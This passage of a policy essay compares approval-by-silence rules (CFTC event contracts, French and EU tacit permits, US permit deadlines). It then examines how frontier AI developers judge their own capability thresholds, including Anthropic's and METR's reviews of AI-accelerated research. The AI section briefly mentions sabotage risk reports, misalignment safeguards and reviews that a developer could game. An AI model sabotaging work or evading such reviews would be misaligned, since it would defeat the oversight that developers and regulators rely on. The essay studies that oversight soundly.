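- By day 15, staff give the exchange a statement of their concerns.
- By day 30, the exchange may answer and offer to change the contract.
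- By day 60, staff may recommend a decision, with a copy to the exchange.
- By day 70, the exchange may reply to the recommendation.
- By day 90, the CFTC may issue an order, which must weigh the arguments on both sides and explain any departure from earlier decisions.

The exchange could still sue afterwards, as Kalshi did. Trading could continue throughout, because the CFTC reads the law as letting it ask for a suspension but not demand one. The agency acknowledged that customers might therefore trade contracts it later found contrary to the public interest. It expected that an exchange could cancel a prohibited contract and refund the purchase price and fees, though customers would lose any gains. Refunds are manageable for a contract on an award ceremony but would be much harder for a sports market with over a million accounts, where the CFTC would face a difficulty like the FTC's when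 it challenged Meta's purchases years after they closed.

Under the proposal, a review would end if 90 days passed without an order, and the contract could stay on the market. A contract that the CFTC had never reviewed would get the same status 100 days after it was listed. The CFTC would treat its inaction as a final decision, whereas the older rule let it begin a review at any time. This is a stronger form of tacit approval than the one-day notice provides, and it would apply to the most contentious products.

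Such procedures are defensible because an exchange that knows the agency's concerns can fix a contract, and a reasoned order is more likely to survive in court than the one Judge Cobb set aside. But Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, argues that industry-friendly regulators are misapplying the law to bind themselves with red tape. His criticism is strongest on the ten-day limit, because the CFTC noted that the statute sets no deadline for starting a review. With thousands of contracts listed, officials may first learn of a problem from a complaint, and one that arrived on day 20 would be too late for them to start a review.

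### Too few staff, or a decision not to object

The CFTC is short of staff. It had about 700 employees in late 2024 and about 550 a year later, while the futures markets it oversees had a notional value of around $31 trillion in 2025. In June 2026 it was supervising 45 exchanges and trading platforms and had 21 applications pending. It admits that the number of event contracts may make individual reviews burdensome, and it proposed to deal with similar contracts in a single order.

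A lack of staff does not explain how the CFTC handled sports contracts. Before 2016, EPA officials let chemicals onto the market partly because they had too little information or time to object. The CFTC, by contrast, knew about sports contracts from the start, because they were in the news and states were suing over them. It needed to review only one contract as a test case, and it had completed such reviews in 2012 and 2023.

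The agency also put effort into defending these markets. In February 2026 it filed a brief supporting Nadex in the exchange's case against Nevada. The same month the CFTC (2026) withdrew a 2024 proposal to ban event contracts on the listed activities as whole categories, including sports and elections. In October it proposed codifying its view that states have no power over these markets, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. If the agency had only been short of staff, it might have welcomed help from the 50 states or kept the proposed ban, which would have required far fewer reviews.

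The change followed the election, without any amendment to the statute. Ilya Beylin, a law professor quoted in DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps*, said the June proposal reflected "the philosophy and the strategic goals of the current commission". A rule can legitimately do that, since Congress wrote that the CFTC "may" prohibit these contracts, and an elected administration can decide that they do more good than harm. The agency argues that event contracts let people hedge against risks that no other product covers, and that their prices provide useful information. It cites Federal Reserve research on Kalshi's economic forecasts, which is better evidence for the value of contracts on inflation than of those on football.

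The CFTC also has a respectable legal case for its position. It lost in court in 2024, and it argues that the statute requires a finding about specific contracts, so it cannot ban a category in advance. It did ask for comments on the opposite reading. The 2024 ruling did not settle the matter for sports, because Judge Cobb decided only that elections are not gaming. The June proposal defines gaming to include sports and then sets out when sports contracts would be acceptable.

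The CFTC adopted the final rule on 4 December 2026. It keeps a 90-day review, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), and takes effect 60 days after official publication. On 3 December, the agency had proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and the use of credit cards to fund accounts, Gayed reports. Another new rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting from 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). Having declined to stop sports contracts, the agency is now regulating how exchanges sell them, about two years after the first contracts went on sale.

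## Permits granted by silence in Europe and the United States

A futures exchange can certify its own contract and start trading it the next day. Someone who wants to open a scrapyard or build a block of flats usually has to apply for a permit first, but in many places the applicant gets it automatically if the authority doesn't answer in time. The application has to contain whatever the authority would need to make a decision, which is usually more than a notice contains.

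### The European rule

Article 13 of the Services Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2006/123/EC*, 2006) makes approval by silence the default for service businesses unless a government can justify another arrangement, for instance to protect third parties such as neighbours. The authority must also acknowledge each application and tell the applicant the deadline and how to seek redress. The directive excludes health care, transport, financial services and gambling, so its rule has never covered many of the riskier services.

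Italy went further in 2005, when a decree-law made silence count as approval for most applications to authorities, whether or not they came from service businesses. The statute excludes applications that concern the environment, cultural heritage, defence, public security, immigration or health. Italy has a faster procedure for activities that only have to meet fixed conditions. A café owner, for example, certifies that the premises meet them and can open the same day, and the authority generally has 60 days to intervene.

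Spain's 2015 law on administrative procedure also treats silence as approval unless another law provides otherwise. Silence still means refusal for activities that could damage the environment, for rights over public property and for compensation claims against the state. Once an applicant has tacit approval, a late decision by the authority can only confirm it.

In Germany, a regulator's silence counts as approval only where a specific law says so. The German reply in ACA-Europe's *The judge and inert administration. Administrative discretionary power* (2023), a questionnaire for Europe's highest administrative courts, describes a standard deadline of three months, which the authority can extend once if the case is difficult. The areas it lists include railways, some planning decisions, farmland sales, chemical laboratories and the import of infectious material, so governments do not always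 exclude dangerous activities from approval by silence.

EU institutions seldom treat their own silence as approval. National authorities carry out most EU law (Athanasiadou and Eliantonio, 2020, *Silence of the EU Authorities*). When an EU institution fails to act, the general remedy is a court ruling that the failure was unlawful, but the applicant still has no decision. Merger control, where a missed deadline clears the deal, is an exception.

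*The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law* (Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, 2020) compares 13 countries and reports that no legal system relies on a single rule and that exceptions sometimes outnumber the rule. According to the publisher's summary, the trend towards approval by silence is controversial and meets resistance in practice. Romania has been moving from approval by silence towards refusal by silence. The Netherlands granted many building permits by silence from 2010, but its Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, ended this for environmental permits.

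### France reverses a rule from 1864

For a century and a half, silence from a French authority counted as a refusal, which the applicant could challenge in court. A law of 12 November 2013 reversed the rule, so an applicant who hears nothing for two months now has permission. The change applied to the central government from November 2014 and to local authorities and social security bodies a year later.

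The government added the reversal to a bill that was already before parliament, and then had to work out which procedures the new rule could safely cover. Portelli and Sueur (2015), in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, evaluated the result for the French Senate. Silence now meant approval in 1,200 of about 3,600 central government procedures, up from 400 before the reform, and still meant refusal in the other 2,400. In 470 of the 1,200, the authority had more than two months to respond.

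About 1,800 of the exceptions rest on grounds in the law itself, such as national security, public order, constitutional rights and France's international commitments. The government created the other 600, including one for applications to register a boat, by decree. It did so because of the subject of the decision or for reasons of "good administration", a phrase that Portelli told his fellow senators was vague.

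The list is hard for applicants to use. Portelli and Sueur give the example of a parent dealing with the education system. Silence means yes after two months if the parent asks to move a child to another school partway through a stage of education, and after three months if the request is for a primary school outside the family's catchment area. It means no after two months for a place in the classes that prepare students for the elite colleges, and after eight months for a room in a university residence. To check an exception, the parent would have had to search 42 decrees. Senator Pierre-Yves Collombat said during the committee's debate that the reform had made matters more complicated and missed its aim.

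The government defended the principle in its reply to *Question écrite n° 88471*, a written question from Morel-A-L'Huissier about the Senate's findings. It said that citizens no longer bear the negative effects of an authority's silence, but that is true only of the procedures the rule covers.

By mid-2016, the official French lists contained about 1,500 procedures where silence meant approval and 1,520 where it meant refusal, according to Desprairies, a doctoral researcher in Paris, in *O silencio positivo no dereito francés* (2016). The Senate's figures come from different lists, so comparing the two doesn't show that the government moved hundreds of procedures from one category to the other. Desprairies concludes that the law effectively has two separate lists and no real general rule.

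French lawmakers are still adjusting both lists. The Assemblée nationale has published an amendment that would cut the two months to forty days. But an October 2026 decree on residence permits gives officials three months to decide on a complete file, after which their silence counts as a refusal (Laamoudi, 2026, *Titres de séjour*).

### Why safety and the environment usually stay out

Approval by silence can't satisfy a law that requires an authority to examine a project before it starts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Belgium on this ground in 2001. Belgian regions allowed tacit decisions on permits for waste, water pollution and large building projects, although EU directives required the authorities to investigate each application first. A government that wanted approval by silence for such projects would have to change the directives.

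Constitutional rights can have the same effect. In 1995 France's Constitutional Council struck down a provision under which silence would have authorised video surveillance of public places. The people being filmed were not the applicants, but they had an interest in someone weighing the request. Portelli and Sueur mention that legislators also did not think an official's inaction should decide refugee status. AP-HP's *Décret n° 2015-1450 du 10 novembre 2015* (2015), a note by the Paris public hospital group, describes similar exceptions in health care, including requests that doctors, pharmacists and midwives make to their professional bodies.

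The exclusions make sense, but they limit what Europe's experience can show about risky products. Most approvals granted by silence in France are for minor matters, such as a special fishing permit or the recognition of a sports club, so a wrong approval does little harm if nobody reads the application. There are exceptions, such as the renewal of approvals for sites that store and dismantle scrapped vehicles, but nobody has published a study of how those sites turned out.

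### How officials gain time

Under the French rules, officials can easily avoid granting a permit by accident. They can stop the clock by asking for missing documents at any point before the deadline, even the day before, as Desprairies points out. A second request has much the same effect in an American merger review.

The law is stricter with applicants when silence would give them a permit, because a request for a missing document then restarts the clock instead of pausing it. Suppose a company applies on 1 March and would get a tacit permit on 1 May. On 30 April the authority asks for an insurance certificate, which the company supplies on 10 May. A new two-month period starts, and the company can't count on a tacit permit until 10 July. If silence meant refusal, the company would have its refusal, and its right to go to court, within a day or so of sending the certificate.

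Where silence means approval, the waiting period also doesn't start until the application reaches the right office. An office that receives an application by mistake must forward it, but has no deadline for doing so and faces no specific penalty for delay. Where silence means refusal, the period starts when the first office receives the application, even if it is the wrong one.

Desprairies predicted that some officials would reject an application to be safe and consider its merits later, because a tacit approval is more likely to be unlawful when nobody has checked whether the applicant meets the conditions. The prediction is plausible, but Desprairies gives no refusal rates. French officials must give reasons for a refusal, which makes refusing more work than staying silent and gives the applicant something to contest.

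If an authority lets an unlawful approval through, it has four months to withdraw the approval and must explain why it is unlawful. After that, the authority can generally no longer withdraw it. At ACA-Europe's *Seminar in Riga on 27 April 2023* (2023), judges from Europe's highest administrative courts found that one of the main differences between their countries was whether an authority may later depart from its own tacit decision.

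### Three American deadlines

The United States has no general rule on silence, so each law sets its own. The three below are among the best known.

| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts | If the authority misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Permit Streamlining Act | Mostly 60 to 180 days | When the environmental review is over | The project has approval, if the public had proper notice |
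| Federal rule on changes to mobile-phone masts | 60 days | When the company applies | The company may go ahead once it has notified the authority |
| Clean Water Act, section 401 | Up to one year | When the state receives the request | The state loses its veto over a federal licence |

California passed its Permit Streamlining Act in 1977 to speed up decisions on building projects. A city has 30 days to say whether an application is complete and must list what is missing. If it says nothing, the application counts as complete. But the city gets another 30 days each time the developer resubmits. The deadline for deciding on the project starts only when the city has finished its environmental review or decided that the project needs none, and California courts have held that a project can't gain approval by silence before then. A city can therefore take years over the review without missing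 the decision deadline.

Neighbours also have a constitutional right to notice and a hearing before a city approves a project that would substantially affect their property, so the Act now grants approval by silence only if the public had notice. In a 2006 case from San Mateo County, an appeal court found that the applicants had no automatic permit because the notices omitted a warning that the project would be approved if the county failed to act. The notice requirement is fair to neighbours, but it makes automatic approval hard to obtain and easy to contest.

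In June 2025 California tried to close the gap in the timetable with a law called AB 130. It exempts many housing projects in built-up areas from environmental review and requires a decision on them within 30 days after consultation with Native American tribes ends. It also extends the Act to housing permits that leave the city no discretion. These changes should make automatic approval a more serious threat to slow cities, but it is too early for good evidence on whether cities decide faster or refuse more.

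The rule for mobile-phone masts is tighter. In 2012 Congress ordered local authorities to approve changes to an existing mast, such as new antennas, that do not substantially alter its size. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then gave authorities 60 days to decide. They can pause this period if the application is incomplete, but only by naming the missing documents within the first 30 days. They may ask only for what they need to decide whether the change qualifies. After the company resubmits, they have ten days to say that something is still missing, and they can't ask for anything they left out of the first notice.

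Under this rule, the company classifies its own change as minor, and a town that disagrees has to say so within the 60 days. The stakes are limited because the mast already has approval and the company must still obey building and safety codes. Two Maryland counties and several cities argued in court that the federal government was forcing them to issue permits. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015, partly because an automatic permit requires no action from the town. If a town misses the deadline for a new mast, the company can sue but does not get an automatic permit.

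### Withdraw and refile

Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a company that needs a federal licence for a dam or pipeline must ask the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality standards. The state can refuse, which blocks the licence, or add conditions. If it doesn't act within a reasonable period of at most a year, it waives this right. The federal agency must still decide on the licence, so the state's silence removes one check but doesn't approve the project.

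A year is often too short to review a large dam, so some states asked companies to withdraw their requests shortly before the deadline and file them again to gain another year. The most extreme case involved dams on the Klamath River, in California and Oregon. In 2010 the owner, PacifiCorp, agreed with the two states to withdraw and resubmit its request every year while they carried out a settlement on removing the dams. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream, was not party to the settlement and wanted the licensing to proceed. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the states had waived their right to decide, because the same request had been before them for more than a decade.

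Legislators set the deadline to protect applicants from slow officials. On the Klamath, the applicant and the officials both wanted the delay, which harmed a third party. The tribe could use the yearly deadline in its legal argument only because it could show that the applicant and the officials had an agreement. Two other appeals courts read the ruling narrowly in 2021 and 2022, refusing to find a waiver where a state had merely gone along with a company's decision to refile.

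States have also argued that the year starts only when they consider the request complete. A court rejected this in 2018, in a dispute over a New York gas pipeline, because a state could then delay indefinitely by asking for more information. It suggested that a state could refuse an incomplete request "without prejudice", which leaves the company free to apply again. California did this repeatedly to two irrigation districts seeking new dam licences. The districts called the refusals a way around the deadline, but in 2022 the court in Washington held that a refusal counts as acting on the request, even if the state hasn't reached the merits. So the defensive refusals that Desprairies predicted in France have happened lawfully in California.

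### What is known about speed and staff

The evidence on whether these rules make officials faster is poor. Portelli and Sueur say that the French reform produces quicker replies because officials want to avoid accidental approvals, but they give no timings. The German reply to ACA-Europe says there are no reliable figures on missed deadlines. Its author's impression is that authorities miss deadlines because they lack staff or the law is complicated. No study seems to compare approval times, refusals and permit quality before and after a government adopted approval by silence.

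France would be a good place to study the effects of approval by silence. Around 800 central government procedures switched to it in 2014, while 2,400 did not, and local authorities followed a year later. A researcher could compare how refusals and requests for extra documents changed in each group, as Wollmann did with exempt and reportable mergers. The groups would differ because some procedures were excluded for involving unusually sensitive decisions, but the comparison would still be better than anything available now.

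Better evidence exists on what happens when permit offices are short of staff. *State Capacity and Clean Energy Investment* (Wright, 2026) compares 2,118 planned solar projects near the boundaries between districts of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which decides whether builders may disturb wetlands and waterways. Two projects a few miles apart can face similar land and market conditions but deal with different offices, one of which may be busier than usual. To avoid counting the solar projects' own paperwork, Wright measured each office's workload by its other cases, such as docks and levees, relative to its previous three years.

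When an office was one standard deviation busier than normal, projects took about 96 to 144 days longer to reach an outcome, compared with a median of 768 days. The share of projects that developers eventually built hardly changed. The estimates rule out a fall of more than about 4 percentage points, against an average of 30 per cent. Overload at the Corps therefore seems to have delayed projects rather than caused refusals.

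The Corps' inflation-adjusted funding for permit work fell from $204.6 million in fiscal 2016 to $169.7 million in 2024. Its recorded caseload outside energy was about 38 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2016. Wright estimates that slow resolution of solar projects nationwide costs $200 million to $300 million a year in delayed electricity, compared with a funding shortfall of $35 million to $40 million. He calls this comparison illustrative because it extends results from projects near district boundaries to the whole country.

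The study measures the time until a project starts operating or its developer withdraws it, which includes much besides the Corps permit. Wright could link only ten projects to specific Corps records. His data also leave out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a slow office. The result holds in most of his other checks, including one that excludes all Corps cases within 50 kilometres of each project.

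The Corps approves some minor work by silence. Under its "nationwide permits", a builder who has to notify the Corps can generally start 45 days after submitting a complete notice if the office hasn't replied. The builder must wait for an answer if the work might affect an endangered species or a historic site. Comparing these notices with ordinary permits during busy years would show whether overloaded offices let more through under the 45-day rule, but Wright doesn't study approval by silence, and Wright's data don't separate the two types.

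Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines speed up American agencies only modestly. They report that when an agency is late and the law sets no default outcome, a court can usually only order it to act by a new date. Some courts also excuse agencies with a legal deadline from their usual procedures or review their decisions less strictly. Deadlines were associated with more "interim final" rules, which agencies can put into effect before the public has commented. The data cover rule-making, so they are only indirect evidence on permits, but they suggest that part of the speedup comes from skipping steps that let outsiders object.

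### Permits without reasons

Unlike a permit granted by an official, a permit granted by silence has no reasons that a neighbour or competitor can read and challenge in court. In Germany such a permit is as valid as any other, and outsiders can use the same legal remedies against it. But their time limit for doing so starts when the permit arises, according to the German reply to ACA-Europe. If a company applies on 1 March under a three-month deadline, a neighbour's time starts running on 1 June, although no official has written anything that day. The company can ask for written confirmation, but the permit is valid without it.

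In the United States, outsiders may be unable to challenge such a permit in court. In December 2004 the telephone company Verizon asked the FCC to exempt its high-speed data services for business customers from many telephone company rules. The law lets the FCC drop a rule only if it finds that the rule isn't needed to keep prices fair or protect consumers, and that dropping it serves the public interest. But a petition also takes effect automatically if the FCC does not refuse it within a year, or 15 months with an extension. By March 2006 one of the commission's five seats was vacant and the four members were split two to two. The deadline passed on 19 March, and Verizon's petition took effect.

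Sprint Nextel and other rivals sued. In December 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because the FCC had made no decision it could review. Congress had granted the petition through the wording of the statute. Verizon therefore won its exemption without anyone making the findings the law required, and its rivals could not challenge the exemption on its merits.

The FCC did decide similar petitions from AT&T and other companies in 2007, granting less than they had asked for and explaining why. Customers challenged that decision too, and this time the court examined the FCC's reasons and upheld them in 2009. The company whose petition got no answer therefore faced less legal risk than the companies whose petitions the FCC had analysed.

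Changes to American wholesale electricity rates take effect after 60 days unless the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) steps in. In 2014 the operator of New England's grid filed the results of an auction that would pay power plants about $3 billion to be available. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that a plant owner had manipulated the auction. FERC's four commissioners split evenly, so the prices took effect. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed Public Citizen's case because FERC had issued no order for it to review.

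Congress changed the law for electricity in October 2018. If the 60 days run out because the commissioners are split two to two, or because too few are in office to vote, the law now treats the result as an order accepting the new rate. Each commissioner must publish a written explanation of their views, and opponents can ask for a rehearing and then go to court.

The new procedure got its first big test in 2021, when FERC split over new bidding rules for the capacity market run by PJM, which manages the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC. The rules took effect without a majority vote in their favour. Power producers sued, and in December 2023 an appeals court upheld the rules. It reviewed them as it would an ordinary FERC order, treating the supporting commissioners' statements as FERC's reasons.

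The 2018 law works because FERC's commissioners had studied the filing and disagreed about it, so they had views to publish. It doesn't cover a regulator that misses a deadline because nobody read the filing, and in that case a court would have no reasons to examine. It also doesn't apply to the FCC, where a petition like Verizon's could still take effect without a decision that anyone can challenge.

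## Frontier AI developers' assessments of their own capability thresholds

Verizon won its exemption from the FCC without a decision, but it still had to file a petition and wait 15 months. A company that builds a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, decides for itself whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The European and American laws described below require the company to tell officials some things about the model but let it go ahead without waiting for a reply.

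### From a written threshold to a signature

A developer assesses its models against capability thresholds in its own safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four in the version effective from 8 July. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic will treat the research threshold as met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

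The policy defines a dramatic speed-up as "double the rate of progress". Because AI progress compounds, this means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would therefore produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. Doubling each researcher's output is not enough, since experiments may still have to wait for chips. The company has to compare the new rate with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It may count the threshold as met based on what it expects as well as what it observes.

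Companies can't test directly for most of these dangers, so they use substitutes. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety document that accompanies a model), Anthropic described a trial in which volunteers had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 per cent. The model clearly helped, but nobody knows what score on a written plan would indicate the ability to carry out a real attack.

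The decision therefore depends on whether staff can rule the danger out. Anthropic could not confidently rule it out for Opus 4 in May 2025, so it switched on stronger safeguards without having concluded that the model needed them. OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded overnight, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its policy. It told the public the next day.

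Counting doubt as crossing a threshold is a cautious default, but the company decides how much doubt is enough. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for AI research. It conceded that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

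At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it and decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. The company needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rival models already pose.

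Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Google DeepMind (2025) explains that its staff look for early warnings in tests, analyse the model's overall abilities and decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. The April 2026 version of the framework added "tracked" levels in some areas. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers these a real improvement, but finds the new governance section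 thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven cover elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. A company that does this half-heartedly will underestimate what its customers can get the model to do.

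### What the law adds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, the notice can be due before the model exists.

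The provider may argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer and doesn't treat its silence as approval. On the natural reading, the model keeps its classification until the Commission accepts the argument, whereas under the Article 6 exemption the provider's own view stands until an authority overturns it. Delay does little harm under this rule, because the classification doesn't keep a model off the market but does require the provider to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

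The computing threshold is easy to apply, but it becomes a weaker measure of danger each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years later with about a ninth of the computing. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold. It can evaluate a model and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

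The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, details how developers can comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. It is much fuller than the few lines a provider enters in the EU database for a system it has exempted, but the AI Office has no period to object before sale.

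California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They must publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

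New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature later agreed to amendments that removed this ban.

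A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal that Congress override many of them.

| Rule | Notice | Deadline for officials to object | If officials do nothing | Later power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | To the Commission, within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations | None | The extra duties apply, and the model can go on sale | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw, fine |
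| Code of Practice | Model report, by release or up to 15 working days later | None | Sales continue | The Commission's powers under the Act |
| SB 53 | Public report at release, regular summaries on internal use | None | Sales continue | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published framework, incident reports | None | Sales continue | Fine of up to $3 million for repeat violations |

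None of the laws in the table has a waiting period, so none creates tacit approval in the sense of the old chemicals rule. They are closer to notify and proceed. SB 53 also holds a company to whatever it has chosen to write, so the wording of a private document has legal consequences. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European code. It covers reports on models, advice from outside experts and changes to the framework itself.

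OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 because its framework called for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) at that level and OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

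Both sides may be reading the sentence honestly, and their dispute is narrow. But OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition its interpretation added. The Midas Project could only complain, since SB 53 leaves it to the attorney general to enforce these duties.

### Anthropic's August report and METR's November figures

The best evidence on the accuracy of developers' self-assessments comes from Anthropic, partly because it has let outsiders examine them. Its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models already scored near the top of its best task-based tests, which therefore no longer measured progress. The company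 also disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

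The public wording was defensible as a statement of the central estimate, but readers had no way of knowing that the company thought it might already have crossed the threshold of a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic uses the threshold as an early warning.

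METR had already objected in May, when it reviewed the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report and did not think that part adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and not enough detail in its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR was more positive in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finding the evidence generally clearly presented but wanting more analysis in places.

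METR then made its own estimate of the speed-up. From 12 August to 29 October, staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. The results, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them, were as follows:

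- Scores on a broad index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.
- METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, and called this very uncertain.

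These figures can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because a factor of two lies well inside the interval. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless concluded from METR's report that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

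Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for research that speeds up AI, but the public has METR's conclusions and only part of the basis for them. METR was at least able to say what kinds of evidence were missing, in a table of what it could and could not discuss.

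In the week of METR's report, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended S-1 of 10 November 2026 said that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The company's public position went from "not yet" in August to "met" in November, while the estimates stayed close to two, as one would expect when a company has to give a yes or no answer about a number this uncertain.

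The late declaration seems to have done little harm here. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory if the company has redacted important parts of its risk report, and METR was already reviewing the report. But the company itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and its own officers, board or trust judge whether the redactions are important. If a company wrongly concluded that it was below the threshold, it would also avoid the review most likely to correct the mistake, unless the trust asked for one.

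### What outside reviewers can see

METR's access has depended on Anthropic's consent, and the terms have varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but it relied on ordinary access to the model and on a questionnaire and interview that the company answered. For the November assessment, Anthropic could make redactions, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made them.

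These reviewers took no payment for the November assessment or the Mythos test, which makes them a better check than the food industry's expert panels, whose members the manufacturer often picks and pays. But they depend on the developer to invite them back. When METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. So its findings are good evidence only about companies that cooperate.

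Outside experts can also be less accurate than the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that someone who looks only at released models can argue that the rate of progress has hardly changed. The acceleration is clear when unreleased internal models are included, but only the developer has access to those. A regulator without that access would have made the same mistake.

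### An outside test of a "Critical" rating

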